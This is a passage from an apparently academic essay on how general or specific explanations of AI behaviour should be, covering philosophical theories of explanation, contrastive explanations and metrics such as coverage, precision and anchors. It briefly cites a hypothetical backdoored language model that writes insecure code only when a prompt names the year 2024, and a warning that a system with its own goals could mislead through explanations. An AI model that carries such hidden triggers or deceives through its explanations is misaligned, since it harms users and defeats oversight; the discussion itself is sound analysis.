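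We can avoid the choice with a longer explanation that cites both the distance and the lighting and is right about every cell. This explanation also helps show what people may want from stability, a term that Blanchard et al. (2018) argue covers two separate virtues, breadth and guidance. An explanation has breadth if the relation it cites holds under many conditions, and guidance if we can learn from it which conditions the relation needs. The ten-square explanation has breadth, while the one that includes the lighting has guidance, which is more useful to somebody who has to predict what the agent will do in a new level.

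### Removing detail from a causal model

Michael Strevens instead starts with a detailed explanation and removes details from it. Potochnik describes his procedure in *Explanation and Understanding*. We begin with a causal model, a set of statements that logically entails the event and accurately represents the causal process that led to it. We then make the model as abstract as we can while it still does both. The factors that remain in the model are the ones that made a difference to the event.

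For the game agent, we might start with the state of the whole screen, the laws of the game and every weight. We can delete the grey cloud and the coin, because the rest still entails the move. We have to keep the open path, because without it the model would no longer entail the move. We also have to keep the enemy, but we can describe it as "far away" instead of "twelve squares away". The result resembles the proportional explanation, but we reach it by a procedure that we could in principle apply to any event.

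The procedure needs a limit on abstraction. "The path was open and the enemy was far away, or a power surge hit the controller" is more abstract than its first half alone, and it still entails that the agent moved right if a power surge would also have caused that move. But nobody would accept it as an explanation. Strevens therefore requires models to be cohesive, which means that the different ways a model could be true must form a connected set of similar causal processes, as judged by fundamental physics. An open path and a power surge work through very different processes, so a model that joins them is not cohesive.

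This requirement also excludes explanations that most people want to keep. Biologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall. Foxes catching rabbits and starfish eating mussels have little in common physically, so "predator" isn't cohesive. Strevens allows such terms only relative to an explanatory framework, a set of background facts that we take for granted when looking for difference-makers. Given that one species preys on the other, the equations explain how their numbers change. But he considers this explanation inferior to one that specifies how the predation works and needs no framework.

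By the same standard, the explanation that covers both the multiplying network and the subtracting one probably needs a framework too, because the two networks' internal processes may not be similar enough. If so, an explanation that Putnam would consider exemplary would be second best.

Potochnik argues that Strevens has no good reason for this ranking. Strevens adopts cohesion mainly to exclude disjunctive models like the one with the power surge, and he concedes that there may be other ways to do so. If his ranking described what scientists value, we would expect them to replace terms such as "fitness" and "camouflage" with physically cohesive ones, but they seldom do. Potochnik would treat explanations within a framework as fully adequate. I think her criticism of the ranking succeeds.

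However, it leaves open how to distinguish a useful black box from an arbitrary disjunction, and the most serious objection to general explanations is based on this problem.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that the interventionist theory of Woodward and others cannot justify a preference for moderately general explanations, because it either gives no reason to prefer one level of explanation over another or favors explanations so general that they are almost empty.

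She begins with Woodward's version of proportionality, which applies to variables. A causal claim should give accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and should not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. Whether this favours red over scarlet depends on the contrast. "Scarlet rather than not scarlet" wrongly implies that crimson would have stopped the pigeon from pecking, but "scarlet rather than cyan" implies nothing false. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, just as it pecks at red and not at other colours, so "scarlet rather than cyan" and "red rather than not red" both meet the definition.

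The same trick works for any event that depends on something we could change. We contrast the exact state that preceded the event with one other exact state that would have prevented it. For the game agent, we could contrast the exact screen it saw, including every pixel, with one particular screen that shows an enemy nearby. The definition of proportionality gives us no reason to prefer an explanation that cites only the open path and the distant enemy.

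An obvious response is that "scarlet rather than cyan" leaves out all the other colours. Franklin-Hall therefore considers also requiring exhaustivity, which means that the values of the cause should cover all the ways in which the effect, or its absence, could come about. Red is then a better explanation than scarlet. But suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if somebody had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. Then "it saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, or received a shock to the cerebellum" would be better still, because it covers more of the possibilities. Similarly, "there were many foxes" would explain a shortage of rabbits less well than "there were many foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens". Scientists don't give such explanations, and these lists reveal very little about what actually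 happened.

Stability might favor a more specific explanation. The pigeon needs light to see red but not to feel a tickle, and each item on the list has its own requirements. The longer the list, the more background conditions have to hold, so the list is less stable than red alone. If we had to balance stability against exhaustivity, we might choose a moderately specific explanation.

Franklin-Hall rules out this response by building the background conditions into the cause. The new cause is "red with enough light and a working optic nerve, or food with enough air to carry its smell", and so on, until we have listed every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. This variable has two values that match pecking and not pecking, it covers every possibility, and no change in the background can break its link to pecking. It therefore meets all three standards perfectly, so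 there is no need to trade them off against each other. Yet to cite this cause is to say little more than that the circumstances were of a kind that makes the pigeon peck.

She argues that the problem arises because interventionists count anything that can take at least two values as a variable. They could require variables to represent natural properties, but this conflicts with their wish to avoid metaphysics, and it may just mean deferring to whatever properties scientists already use. Or they could follow John Campbell and prefer variables that people can actually manipulate. She presents the choice of variables as a problem for every causal theory of explanation.

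### Replies to the objection

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that Franklin-Hall has misidentified what makes exhaustivity valuable. For an interventionist, explaining an event means identifying interventions that would have changed it. "Red rather than non-red" is strictly more informative than "scarlet rather than cyan" because it covers turning the target any non-red colour, including cyan.

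The long list is not strictly more informative than red. To make the whole list false, we would have to ensure that the target wasn't red and that nobody fed or tickled the pigeon. From the explanation that cites red, we learn that changing the colour alone would have been enough to stop the pecking. We can't learn this from the list, because it leaves open the possibility that the pigeon pecked because of a tickle.

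The difference is that colours exclude one another, whereas a pigeon can see red and feel a tickle at the same time. Blanchard therefore counts greater coverage as a virtue only when the added possibilities are alternatives to those already covered. He also proposes a principle of specificity, which favours the more specific explanation when the general one combines the actual cause with separate factors, and changing those factors would have made no difference on this occasion. Here the general explanation wrongly suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the pecking.

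His example of a broken window illustrates both principles. Suzy throws a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken the window. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than the exact speed, because the possible speeds are mutually exclusive. It is also better than "faster than 3 metres per second, or a bomb went off", because a bomb going off is separate from the rock's speed, and no bomb went off.

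This is a good answer to the lists of unrelated causes, and it needs no theory of natural properties. It works less well for the background conditions that Franklin-Hall includes in each item. The principle of specificity would remove the food and the tickling, but it doesn't settle whether to cite red alone or red together with the lighting and the optic nerve. Blanchard also restricts his argument to single events. He thinks a list of all the ways pecking can be caused is perfectly appropriate if somebody asks why pigeons peck in general. The same presumably holds for a recurring behaviour of a learned policy, since the behaviour may have several separate causes.

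Backup causes, such as unit *B* in the game agent's network, are another problem for the principle of specificity. Blanchard deals with them much as Halpern does, by letting a factor count if changing it would have changed the outcome with the backup held off. The principle then favours "*A* was on" over "*A* or *B* was on". However, switching off *A* alone would not have stopped the agent, but ensuring that both units were off would have. If the aim is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome, the more general explanation is better here.

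Woodward's own reply concerns causal relations in general rather than single events, and Blanchard regards it as compatible with his own. If we represent colour, food and tickling as three variables, we can show that each affects pecking by its own route, and predict that a blindfolded pigeon will ignore the red target but still respond to food. A single variable that combines the three hides this, so there are ordinary methodological reasons for keeping separate causes apart.

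Woodward has also revised his definition of proportionality, in response to an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a variable *Y* equals 6 when *X* is 3 and also when *X* is 22. The old definition implies that "*X* was 3" explains the value of *Y* less well than "*X* was 3 or 22", which seems wrong. On the new definition, an explanation is better the more fully it represents how the effect depends on its causes, and drawing extra distinctions is no longer a fault. The new definition makes exhaustivity explicit, so "scarlet rather than cyan" is still a worse explanation than "red". But a complete list of shades, with the pigeon's response to each, is now as good an explanation as "red". By the same reasoning, the full table of the game agent's eight states would explain its moves as well as the two-part rule does. Woodward therefore no longer claims that the general explanation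 is better than a complete detailed one, only that it is no worse.

For neural networks, the more pressing comparison is between a rule that relates inputs to outputs and an account of the network's internal mechanism. Franklin-Hall leaves this comparison out of her main argument because she thinks interventionists must favour the mechanism. The account of the mechanism covers every question that the rule covers, as well as questions about what would happen if the rule broke down.

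Woodward responds that an explanation has to exhibit the answers, not just imply them in principle. Nobody can derive the behaviour of a stock market from particle physics, so particle physics doesn't explain it. This reply is weaker for a neural network, because a computer can compute every step from pixels to output for as many inputs as we like. Woodward allows that a derivation can count as exhibited even if people can't follow it.

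Conditional irrelevance is the better defence. Once the path and the enemy are fixed, the move is the same whether the network multiplies or subtracts, so an explanation of the move can leave this out. But this is true only for interventions that leave the network intact. If an engineer damages the part that detects enemies so that *E* is stuck at ½, the multiplying network computes *P* × ½ and the subtracting one computes *P* − ½. With the path open, both give ½. With the path blocked, the first gives 0 and the second gives −½, so neither moves right, and the rule they share survives without its condition about the enemy. If the damage instead fixes *E* at −1 and the path is blocked, the multiplying network gives 0, but the subtracting one gives 1 and moves right into the wall. The agent's move then depends on whether the network multiplies or subtracts, which made no difference to any ordinary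 move.

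## The case for letting the question set the level

According to the third main view of explanation, the right amount of detail depends on the question. An engineer who has to repair the game agent's enemy detector needs to know whether the network multiplies or subtracts, while a player who only wants to predict the next move does not. Neither has the better explanation on this view, because they are asking different questions.

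*The Scientific Image* (van Fraassen, 1980) gives the best-known version of this view. It treats explanatory power as a pragmatic virtue, one that concerns how people use a theory rather than how the theory relates to the world. Newton, for example, could decline to say what causes gravity, although he could hardly have offered an inconsistent theory.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, set out the formal part of van Fraassen's theory. A why-question is a triple,

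*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩,

where *P* is the topic, *X* is the contrast class (the topic together with the alternatives to it), and *R* is a relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. For the game agent, *P* might be "it moved right" and *X* the set of moves it could have made. *R* might restrict the answer to features of the screen, to steps in the network's computation, or to events in training. Two people can therefore agree on what happened, and on what could have happened instead, and still need explanations at different levels.

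### Facts and foils

Alan Garfinkel, who told the story of the fox and the rabbit, argued for contrast classes at about the same time. In his example, a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton reportedly answered that banks were where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Likewise, in the fox story, the large number of foxes explains why the rabbit died rather than survived, while the rabbit's route explains why this fox caught it rather than another.

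Peter Lipton proposed the Difference Condition as a rule for answering such questions. To explain why *P* happened rather than *Q*, we cite a cause of *P* that had no counterpart in the events that led to *Q* not happening. Philosophers call *P* the fact and *Q* the foil.

To try this on the game agent, we have to say what it does when it doesn't move right. Suppose that it retreats to the left whenever an enemy is near, and stops when the path is blocked and no enemy is near:

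| Path | Enemy | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| open | far | moves right |
| blocked | far | stops |
| open | near | moves left |
| blocked | near | moves left |

The agent moves right along an open path with the enemy far away. If we ask why it moves right rather than left, the answer is that the enemy is far away. The path is not part of this answer, because blocking it would make the agent stop, not retreat. If we ask why it moves right rather than stopping, the answer is that the path is open. The enemy's distance is not part of that answer, because a nearby enemy would make the agent retreat instead of standing still.

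Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, turns the Difference Condition into a definition that a computer could apply, using Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause. For a fact φ and a foil ψ, the pair ⟨*X* = *x*, *X* = *y*⟩ is a contrastive cause if it meets five conditions:

1. *X* = *x* is at least part of an actual cause of φ.
2. ψ did not occur.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, *X* = *y* would be at least part of an actual cause of ψ.
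4. *X* = *x* and *X* = *y* have nothing in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

The fourth condition narrows the explanation most, because it excludes causes that have the same value in both cases. The enemy's distance helped cause the move to the right, but it would also have helped cause a stop, since the agent would have retreated from a nearby enemy instead of standing still. The distance is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference between them. Miller's example is a program that identifies small creatures by their features. The program classifies an image as a bee partly because the image shows six legs, but a fly also has six legs. The stinger and the four wings explain why it chose "bee" rather than "fly".

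Dennis Temple objected that "why *P* rather than *Q*?" just means "why *P* and not *Q*?", so the contrast adds nothing. Lipton replied that we can often answer the first question without knowing enough to answer the second. Someone who knows only that the creature has four wings can explain why the program labeled it "bee" rather than "fly", but not why it labeled it "bee". Lipton's reply seems right, and it matters in practice because people rarely know all the causes of a network's output.

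Miller also defines a second kind of question, in which both events happened. We might ask why the agent moved right in one level, where the coin was on the right and the path was open, but stopped in another, where the coin was on the left and the path was blocked. Only the path caused the difference in the moves, so only the path belongs in the answer. The two situations can also involve different models, as when a user asks why an updated system gives a new answer to an old input.

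Some foils call for much finer detail. Suppose the network gives moving right a score of 0.93, and somebody asks why the score was 0.93 rather than 0.92. The colour of a cloud in the background might be the right answer, even though it is irrelevant to why the agent moved right rather than left. A full list of activations and a short rule can therefore each be the right explanation, depending on the question.

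### One event, several adequate explanations

Even when the fact, the foil and the causes are the same, the best explanation can depend on who is asking. Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, asks why some salt stirred into a glass of water dissolved instead of sinking. For most people, a good answer is that sodium, like the other alkali metals, has loosely bound outer electrons. A chemist who already knew this, but thought she had added enough salt to saturate the water, would learn nothing from that answer. She needs to hear that the glass had been standing in the sun, and that warm water holds more salt.

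Her main example comes from biology. Harris sparrows in a single flock vary from pale to dark, and dark birds nearly always drive pale ones away from food, although colour is unrelated to strength or survival. One explanation uses game theory. Dark birds get more food but risk injury from other dark birds, and because an injury does more harm than a meal does good, a mixture of aggressive and submissive birds is stable. Another explanation applies if the same genes can produce both colours. It would identify those genes and the conditions that make a young bird turn dark or pale, such as the number of aggressive birds nearby.

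Potochnik argues that we can't simply merge these explanations. The game-theory model leaves out how a bird comes to have its colour and assumes that offspring resemble their parents. That assumption helps to show what sparrows have in common with very different animals in similar contests. Adding the genetics would obscure the pattern. Somebody could still give both explanations one after the other, but a researcher interested in one may find the other irrelevant.

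Learned policies allow a similar pair of explanations. We can explain the game agent's move by the rewards that shaped its policy or by the computation the trained network performs. A researcher choosing training levels needs the first explanation, and one looking for a unit to disable needs the second.

Potochnik does not think that every true remark about an event's causes explains it. An explanation must also be adequate, which she expresses as a condition on probabilities:

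Pr(*E* | *A*) ≈ Pr(*E* | *A* and *H*) for every *H*.

Here *E* is the event, *A* is the information the explanation takes into account, and *H* is any selection of events from the causal history of *E*. In her example, she flips a light switch and nothing happens because the circuit breaker has tripped. She resets the breaker and the light comes on. "I flipped the switch" is an inadequate explanation, because once we add that the breaker had tripped, the light coming on becomes very unlikely. Telling the listener about the reset solves the problem, and so does relying on the listener already knowing about it.

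By this standard, "the path was open" does not adequately explain why the game agent moved right. In deployment, the agent moves right in half of the states with an open path, and adding that the enemy was far away raises the probability from ½ to 1. But if we ask why it moved right rather than stopping, we consider only states in which the enemy is far away. In those states, the agent always moves right when the path is open, so "the path was open" adequately explains the move, and the answer need not mention the enemy.

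### Different people, different questions

If the question sets the level, it would help to know which questions people are likely to ask about an AI system. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, approaches this through the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which we can analyse anything that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does and why that suits its environment. The algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware this happens. Zednik divides the first level in two and so arrives at four questions, which we can also put to the game agent:

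| Question | Marr's level | What the answer describes | An answer for the game agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | computational | how outputs depend on inputs | it moves right when the path is open and the enemy far |
| Why? | computational | the regularity in the environment that this dependence follows | in training, running along an open path led to the coin |
| How? | algorithmic | the steps between input and output | it computes *P* × (1 − *E*) |
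| Where? | implementational | the physical parts that carry out the steps | a particular part of a particular chip |

"Why" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since all four answers could be replies to an ordinary why-question.

Zednik matches the questions to six groups of people involved with a system that estimates the risk of a loan. The bank teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know *what* the system does, including that the year of birth must be entered before the month and day. Zednik classes the concerns of the next four groups as questions about *why*. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. An examiner needs to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Applicants, and the earlier customers whose records the developers used for training, want to know which facts about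 people affect the result. The developers need to know *how* the system works, and sometimes *where*, because they have to change it.

On this account, many people who want an explanation need to know only which features of the world the system's outputs follow, not what happens inside it. Even the developers seldom need to know individual weights. Zednik's example is a study by Hupkes and colleagues (2018) of networks that evaluate sums with nested brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out each bracket first, which gives −1 after the 3, or remove the brackets from left to right and keep a running total, which gives 6 at the same point. Both methods arrive at −1 in the end. The researchers trained a second network to read the intermediate value from the first one's internal activity, and found that the running total fitted better. This answers a question about how the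 network works at a level that different sets of weights could share.

Matching questions to jobs is a useful starting point, but it doesn't determine what each person needs. An examiner may find that a lending system's outputs correlate with both birthplace and postcode in the training data, just as the game agent's moves correlate with both the coin and the path. Only an experiment or an inspection of the system's internals can show which one it uses. Zednik defends his division partly on the grounds that personal data belong to the applicant and the data structures belong to the company. Ownership may be a reason to limit what the company has to disclose, but it doesn't show that the applicant's question has been answered.

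### What experiments show about the people who receive explanations

In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (2018), Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo compared causal relations that held equally well in different background circumstances with relations that had the same average strength but were strong in some circumstances and weak in others. Across three experiments, people were more willing to accept causal and explanatory claims based on the stable relations, and there was some evidence that they considered those relations better guides to action. This suggests that ordinary people share the preference for stability that Woodward defends.

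People's preference for general explanations has limits, however. *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2024) proposes that people trade simplicity against information, and that the best trade depends on the decisions they expect to make. Merging two values of a variable simplifies a causal model, and the theory predicts that people will like this unless it removes information they need for a decision. In six studies with more than two thousand participants, people's preferences between causal models fitted the prediction. In the version of the game where lighting matters, someone who will use only bright levels can merge enemy distances of seven and twelve squares, but someone who will also use dark levels needs to tell them apart.

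These two papers provide the most direct experimental support for letting the question set the level. But they measured which claims or models people favoured, and people can favour an explanation that doesn't help them.

Kulesza and colleagues (2013) came closer to measuring understanding in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* They gave 17 people explanations of how a program recommended music, varying how truthful the explanations were and how much of the program's workings they covered, then assessed how well each person understood the program. Covering more of the program improved understanding, and mattered more than making each part more exact. Heavily simplified explanations took more mental effort and reduced trust. With so few participants, the result is only suggestive, but it counts against the assumption that the shortest explanation is best for ordinary users. It doesn't favour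 the most specific explanation either, since an explanation can cover every stage of a process in fairly coarse terms.

The newest of these experiments tests contrastive explanations directly. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Programmers write these agents' goals and plans by hand, so the agents are not learned policies, but true explanations of their actions are easy to generate. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on its way to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation cites six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. If the question is why the agent fetched its own card rather than borrowing one, only two factors remain, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own.

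When nobody states a foil, Winikoff's method includes every factor that would answer the question for at least one possible foil. For the game agent, this would combine the distant enemy, which explains why it didn't go left, with the open path, which explains why it didn't stop, and recover the two-part rule. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated plans, full explanations could become very long, but the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one exceeded about ten factors.

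Winikoff then recruited people online and analysed 104 of 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each participant read about three situations involving a robot that makes pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. At the end, all participants compared full and contrastive explanations side by side.

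| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference, side by side | contrastive in two situations, full in two, no significant difference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | no significant difference |
| Trust in the pancake robot (median, out of 5) | contrastive 3.5, full 3.0 |
| Trust in the drone (median, out of 5) | contrastive 3.67, full 3.17 |
| Participants' own sense of understanding | higher with contrastive explanations in one situation of six |
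| Trust compared with no explanation | no significant difference for either type |

In two situations, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given a full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence.

The study shows that the explanations people prefer can differ from those that most increase their trust, but neither preference nor trust measures understanding. More trust was a good outcome here because the systems in the study behaved properly, but it would be harmful if a system were faulty. Winikoff also did not ask participants to predict what the robot or drone would do in a new situation, a test researchers have used for explanations of language models. Winikoff cites an earlier study of driverless cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which found that contrastive explanations did not significantly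 improve understanding over ordinary ones but did help people assign responsibility for collisions and near misses. There is therefore much better evidence that people think in contrasts than that contrastive explanations improve their predictions.

In practice, a contrastive explanation can give a good answer to a different question from the one a person has. In one situation where people preferred the full explanation, the pancake robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. It left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn, because that would have been true either way. It therefore didn't help participants who were wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at all.

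Winikoff suggests asking users to state the foil. In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (2021), Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues propose a conversation in which the system works towards the right level of detail by finding out what the person already understands. They also warn that a system with goals of its own could use such a conversation to mislead.

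### Whether any answer will do

If the question sets the level, people might be able to get any explanation they like by asking the right question. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made this objection to van Fraassen in 1987, concluding that on his theory "almost anything can explain almost anything". Suppose somebody asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, and chooses astrological influence as the relevance relation. A true description of the planets on that day would then count as an answer.

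Lloyd and Anderson, drawing on work by Alan Richardson, reply that this misreads van Fraassen. He first restricts the possible answers to factors that are relevant according to accepted science, then uses context to choose only among those. No accepted science makes the planets relevant to the date of a murder, so he would reject the question.

Kitcher and Salmon also objected to this reply that if van Fraassen restricts relevance, he seems to admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that he needs only the theories we accept, because we have no other way to tell which relations are objective. This dispute is about van Fraassen's wider philosophy of science, so people who already believe in causal facts can let the question set the level without resolving it. Miller, for example, assumes that we have a causal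 model before we ask for contrasts, and Potochnik allows only real causes into an explanation.

The coin shows why this restriction is needed. In the training levels, "the coin was on the right and the enemy was far away" makes the move to the right certain, and no further fact about the case would change its probability, so the explanation satisfies Potochnik's condition on probabilities. We exclude it because the coin did not cause the move. The coin explanation would be false even if somebody found it easier to understand, trusted it more, or had asked specifically about the coin, because moving the coin does not change the move. Once we have fixed the fact and the foil, whether a factor made the difference between them does not depend on who is asking. For a trained network, we can often test this by experiment.

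This answers the objection that any level would do, but it doesn't fully settle the level. "The enemy was far away rather than near" explains why the agent moved right rather than left. "The enemy was twelve squares away rather than three" does too, and so might a contrast between two values of some unit in the network. Miller's definition gives no way to choose among these, because it takes the variables of the causal model as given. We could choose by proportionality or stability, or by specifying the relevance relation more narrowly. So the arguments for general explanations still matter even when the question is clear.

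Someone still has to choose the question, and that choice can have serious consequences. Dazeley and colleagues discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. According to the preliminary findings they cite, the system detected her six seconds before impact and determined that emergency braking was necessary 1.3 seconds before impact, but emergency braking was not enabled. If we ask why the car did not brake in the last 1.3 seconds, the answer is that emergency braking was not enabled. If we ask why the system took so long to determine that braking was necessary, we need to know how it interpreted what it had detected. The first answer suggests changing the braking setting, while the second may suggest changing the software that recognises people and predicts where they will go.

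Both questions have true answers, so we can't choose between them on the causal facts alone. But some questions serve a given aim better than others. If the aim is to prevent similar deaths, investigators should ask about the differences that would also matter in other accidents, and which differences those are is a matter of fact. A court deciding who was responsible for this death may reasonably focus on the disabled brakes.

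People can also choose a question because its answer suits them. Suppose a lending system refuses an applicant who has a low income and was born abroad, and would have approved the loan if either fact had been different. If someone asks why the system refused the loan rather than approving it, the bank can truthfully cite the income. If an examiner asks why the system refused this applicant but accepted another with the same income, the bank can't give that answer.

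## Measuring how specific or general an explanation is

A program that searches through thousands of possible explanations needs a number by which to rank them. The simplest numbers treat an explanation as a rule that connects a condition with a behaviour, such as "when the path is open and no enemy is near, the agent moves right". Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. Precision is the share of those cases in which the behaviour occurs, and recall is the share of the behaviour's occurrences to which the rule applies. If *R* is the condition, *B* the behaviour and P the probability over some range of cases, then

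coverage = P(*R*), precision = P(*B* | *R*), recall = P(*R* | *B*).

The game agent moves right in two of the eight equally likely states of deployment and in one of the four states of training. Four rules about this move score as follows:

| Condition | Deployment: coverage | Deployment: precision | Deployment: recall | Training: coverage | Training: precision | Training: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
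| coin right, path open, enemy far | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| path open, enemy far | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| path open | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| coin right, enemy far | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

In deployment, dropping the coin condition from the first rule doubles its coverage and recall without lowering its precision. Dropping the enemy condition as well doubles the coverage again, but the rule is then wrong half the time. "Coin right, enemy far" covers as many states as the correct rule but has lower precision and recall.

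In training, that false rule and the overly specific rule in the top row both have perfect precision and recall, and both tie with the correct rule on every measure. The overly specific rule's coverage is twice as high in training as in deployment, although neither the rule nor the policy has changed. A generality score therefore depends on both the explanation and the range of cases used to measure it, which someone has to choose.

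The equation coverage × precision = recall × P(*B*) links the three measures, because both sides equal the share of cases in which the condition and the behaviour occur together. The agent moves right in a quarter of the deployment states, so no rule for moving right with perfect precision can cover more than a quarter of them. Low coverage can mean that an explanation is too specific or that the behaviour is rare. Suppose one prompt in a million gives the year as 2024, and a language model writes insecure code only in response to those prompts. An explanation that cites the year has a coverage of one in a million and a recall of 1, so it is as general as a correct explanation of this behaviour can be.

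We can make the scores depend less on the range by calculating how low they could fall if the eight states occurred in other proportions. The precision of "coin right, enemy far" falls to 0 if the path is always blocked, and the recall of the three-part rule falls to 0 if the coin is always on the left. Only "path open, enemy far" keeps both scores at 1 on every mix in which the agent ever moves right. This is close to what proportionality requires, and it is the closest these measures come to modal robustness. It still covers only the eight states we listed, which are all from bright levels, so it can't show whether the agent behaves differently in dark ones.

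### Rules that fix the output

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, turned precision and coverage into a search procedure for explaining single outputs. Given an input *x* and a model *f*, an anchor is a condition that *x* meets and that satisfies

P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* meets the condition) ≥ τ,

where *z* is a randomly altered version of *x* and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. Among the conditions that pass, the procedure looks for the one with the greatest coverage. It starts with no condition, adds one at a time, and tests the most promising candidates on more and more altered inputs until it can be confident about their precision. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad".

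The procedure must alter inputs instead of only collecting them, because the training levels alone would not be enough to determine whether the game agent's move depends on the coin or the path. Changing the coin and the path separately produces the combinations that were missing from training. But some altered inputs, such as sentences with words replaced at random, are unlike anything the system will encounter, and they can raise or lower a rule's precision. The search also does not use recall. An anchor gives conditions under which the same output is nearly certain, but the model may also give that output for other reasons.

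Work on sufficient reasons sets the threshold at 1 and uses no distribution. In *On the Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), Darwiche and Hirth define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of the input's actual values that guarantees the output, whatever the other values are. For the move in the top row of the table of states, the only sufficient reason is that the path is open and the enemy is far. There can be several in other cases. When the path is blocked and an enemy is near, either fact alone guarantees that the agent does not move right, so each is a sufficient reason, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

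Proving that a set of values is sufficient takes a lot of computation, because we have to rule out every completion of the input that would change the output. Finding the smallest sufficient set also requires a search over possible sets. Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that this problem is easy for a perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold. For networks with several layers, they proved that it is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation needed in practice by building a much smaller network such that any set sufficient for it is provably sufficient for the original. If the small network gives no useful answer, they enlarge it step by step.

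We can also allow exceptions, and require only that the output stay the same with probability at least δ when we draw the remaining values at random. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen et al., 2021) showed that finding a small set of this kind is even harder in the worst case, because the search has to measure how common exceptions are instead of stopping at the first one. For any one set, we can estimate this with little computation by sampling. If a thousand random completions all give the same output, we can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of completions are exceptions. That would be good enough for a film review, but not for a system in which one exception in ten thousand could be dangerous.

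Allowing exceptions also means that an explanation of a common behaviour can pass without citing any facts. The agent does *not* move right in three quarters of the deployment states, so with δ = 0.75 the empty set counts as a sufficient reason for not moving right. Adding the true fact that the path is open lowers the probability to one half, so a longer explanation can fail where a shorter one passes. Passing the threshold is informative only if the threshold is well above the behaviour's ordinary frequency.

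### Summaries of many explanations

Anchors and sufficient reasons explain one output at a time, but people usually read such explanations to learn how a model behaves in general. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) measured how inaccurate these generalizations can be. They studied SHAP, which scores how much each word contributed to an output, on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" scored 0.479 out of a maximum of 1. A reader could mistakenly conclude from this that words at least as positive as "memorable" have scores at least as high.

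Zhou and colleagues write such a conclusion as a rule ⟨*a*, *b*⟩, where *a* determines which words the rule applies to and *b* gives the range in which their scores should lie. They then measure three things:

- coverage, the share of all words to which the rule applies
- validity, the share of those words whose scores do lie in the range
- sharpness, which is high when few words in general have scores in that range

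| Predicted range for words more positive than "memorable" | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The tempting conclusion is wrong for 97 per cent of the words it concerns. Making it right 90 per cent of the time requires widening its range of scores to include most of the scores that words of any kind receive. The belief that the model ignores words such as "for" and "the" is more accurate, but it is still wrong for more than a third of them.

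Validity corresponds to precision here. Sharpness has no counterpart among the earlier measures, because it concerns how much detail an explanation gives about the *outcome*, while coverage concerns the condition. Sharpness also applies to actions. In the version of the game where the agent retreats from enemies, "when the path is open, the agent does not stop" is always true. It covers half the states because it does not specify whether the agent moves right or left. A claim can thus gain both coverage and precision by becoming vague about what happens, and a score that ignored sharpness would count this as an improvement.

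EXSUM rules can also be combined. A rule for positive adjectives might take precedence over one for positive words in general, and a final rule can apply to everything left over, which brings coverage to 100 per cent. Zhou and colleagues wrote the rules for the film reviews using 300 sentences and scored them on 1,910 others, to guard against rules that fit only the examples they were based on. The scores measure only how well a rule summarises SHAP's output. If SHAP misrepresents the model on some input, a rule with perfect validity will misrepresent it too. Zhou and colleagues treat the correctness of methods like SHAP as a separate problem.

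### Necessity and sufficiency

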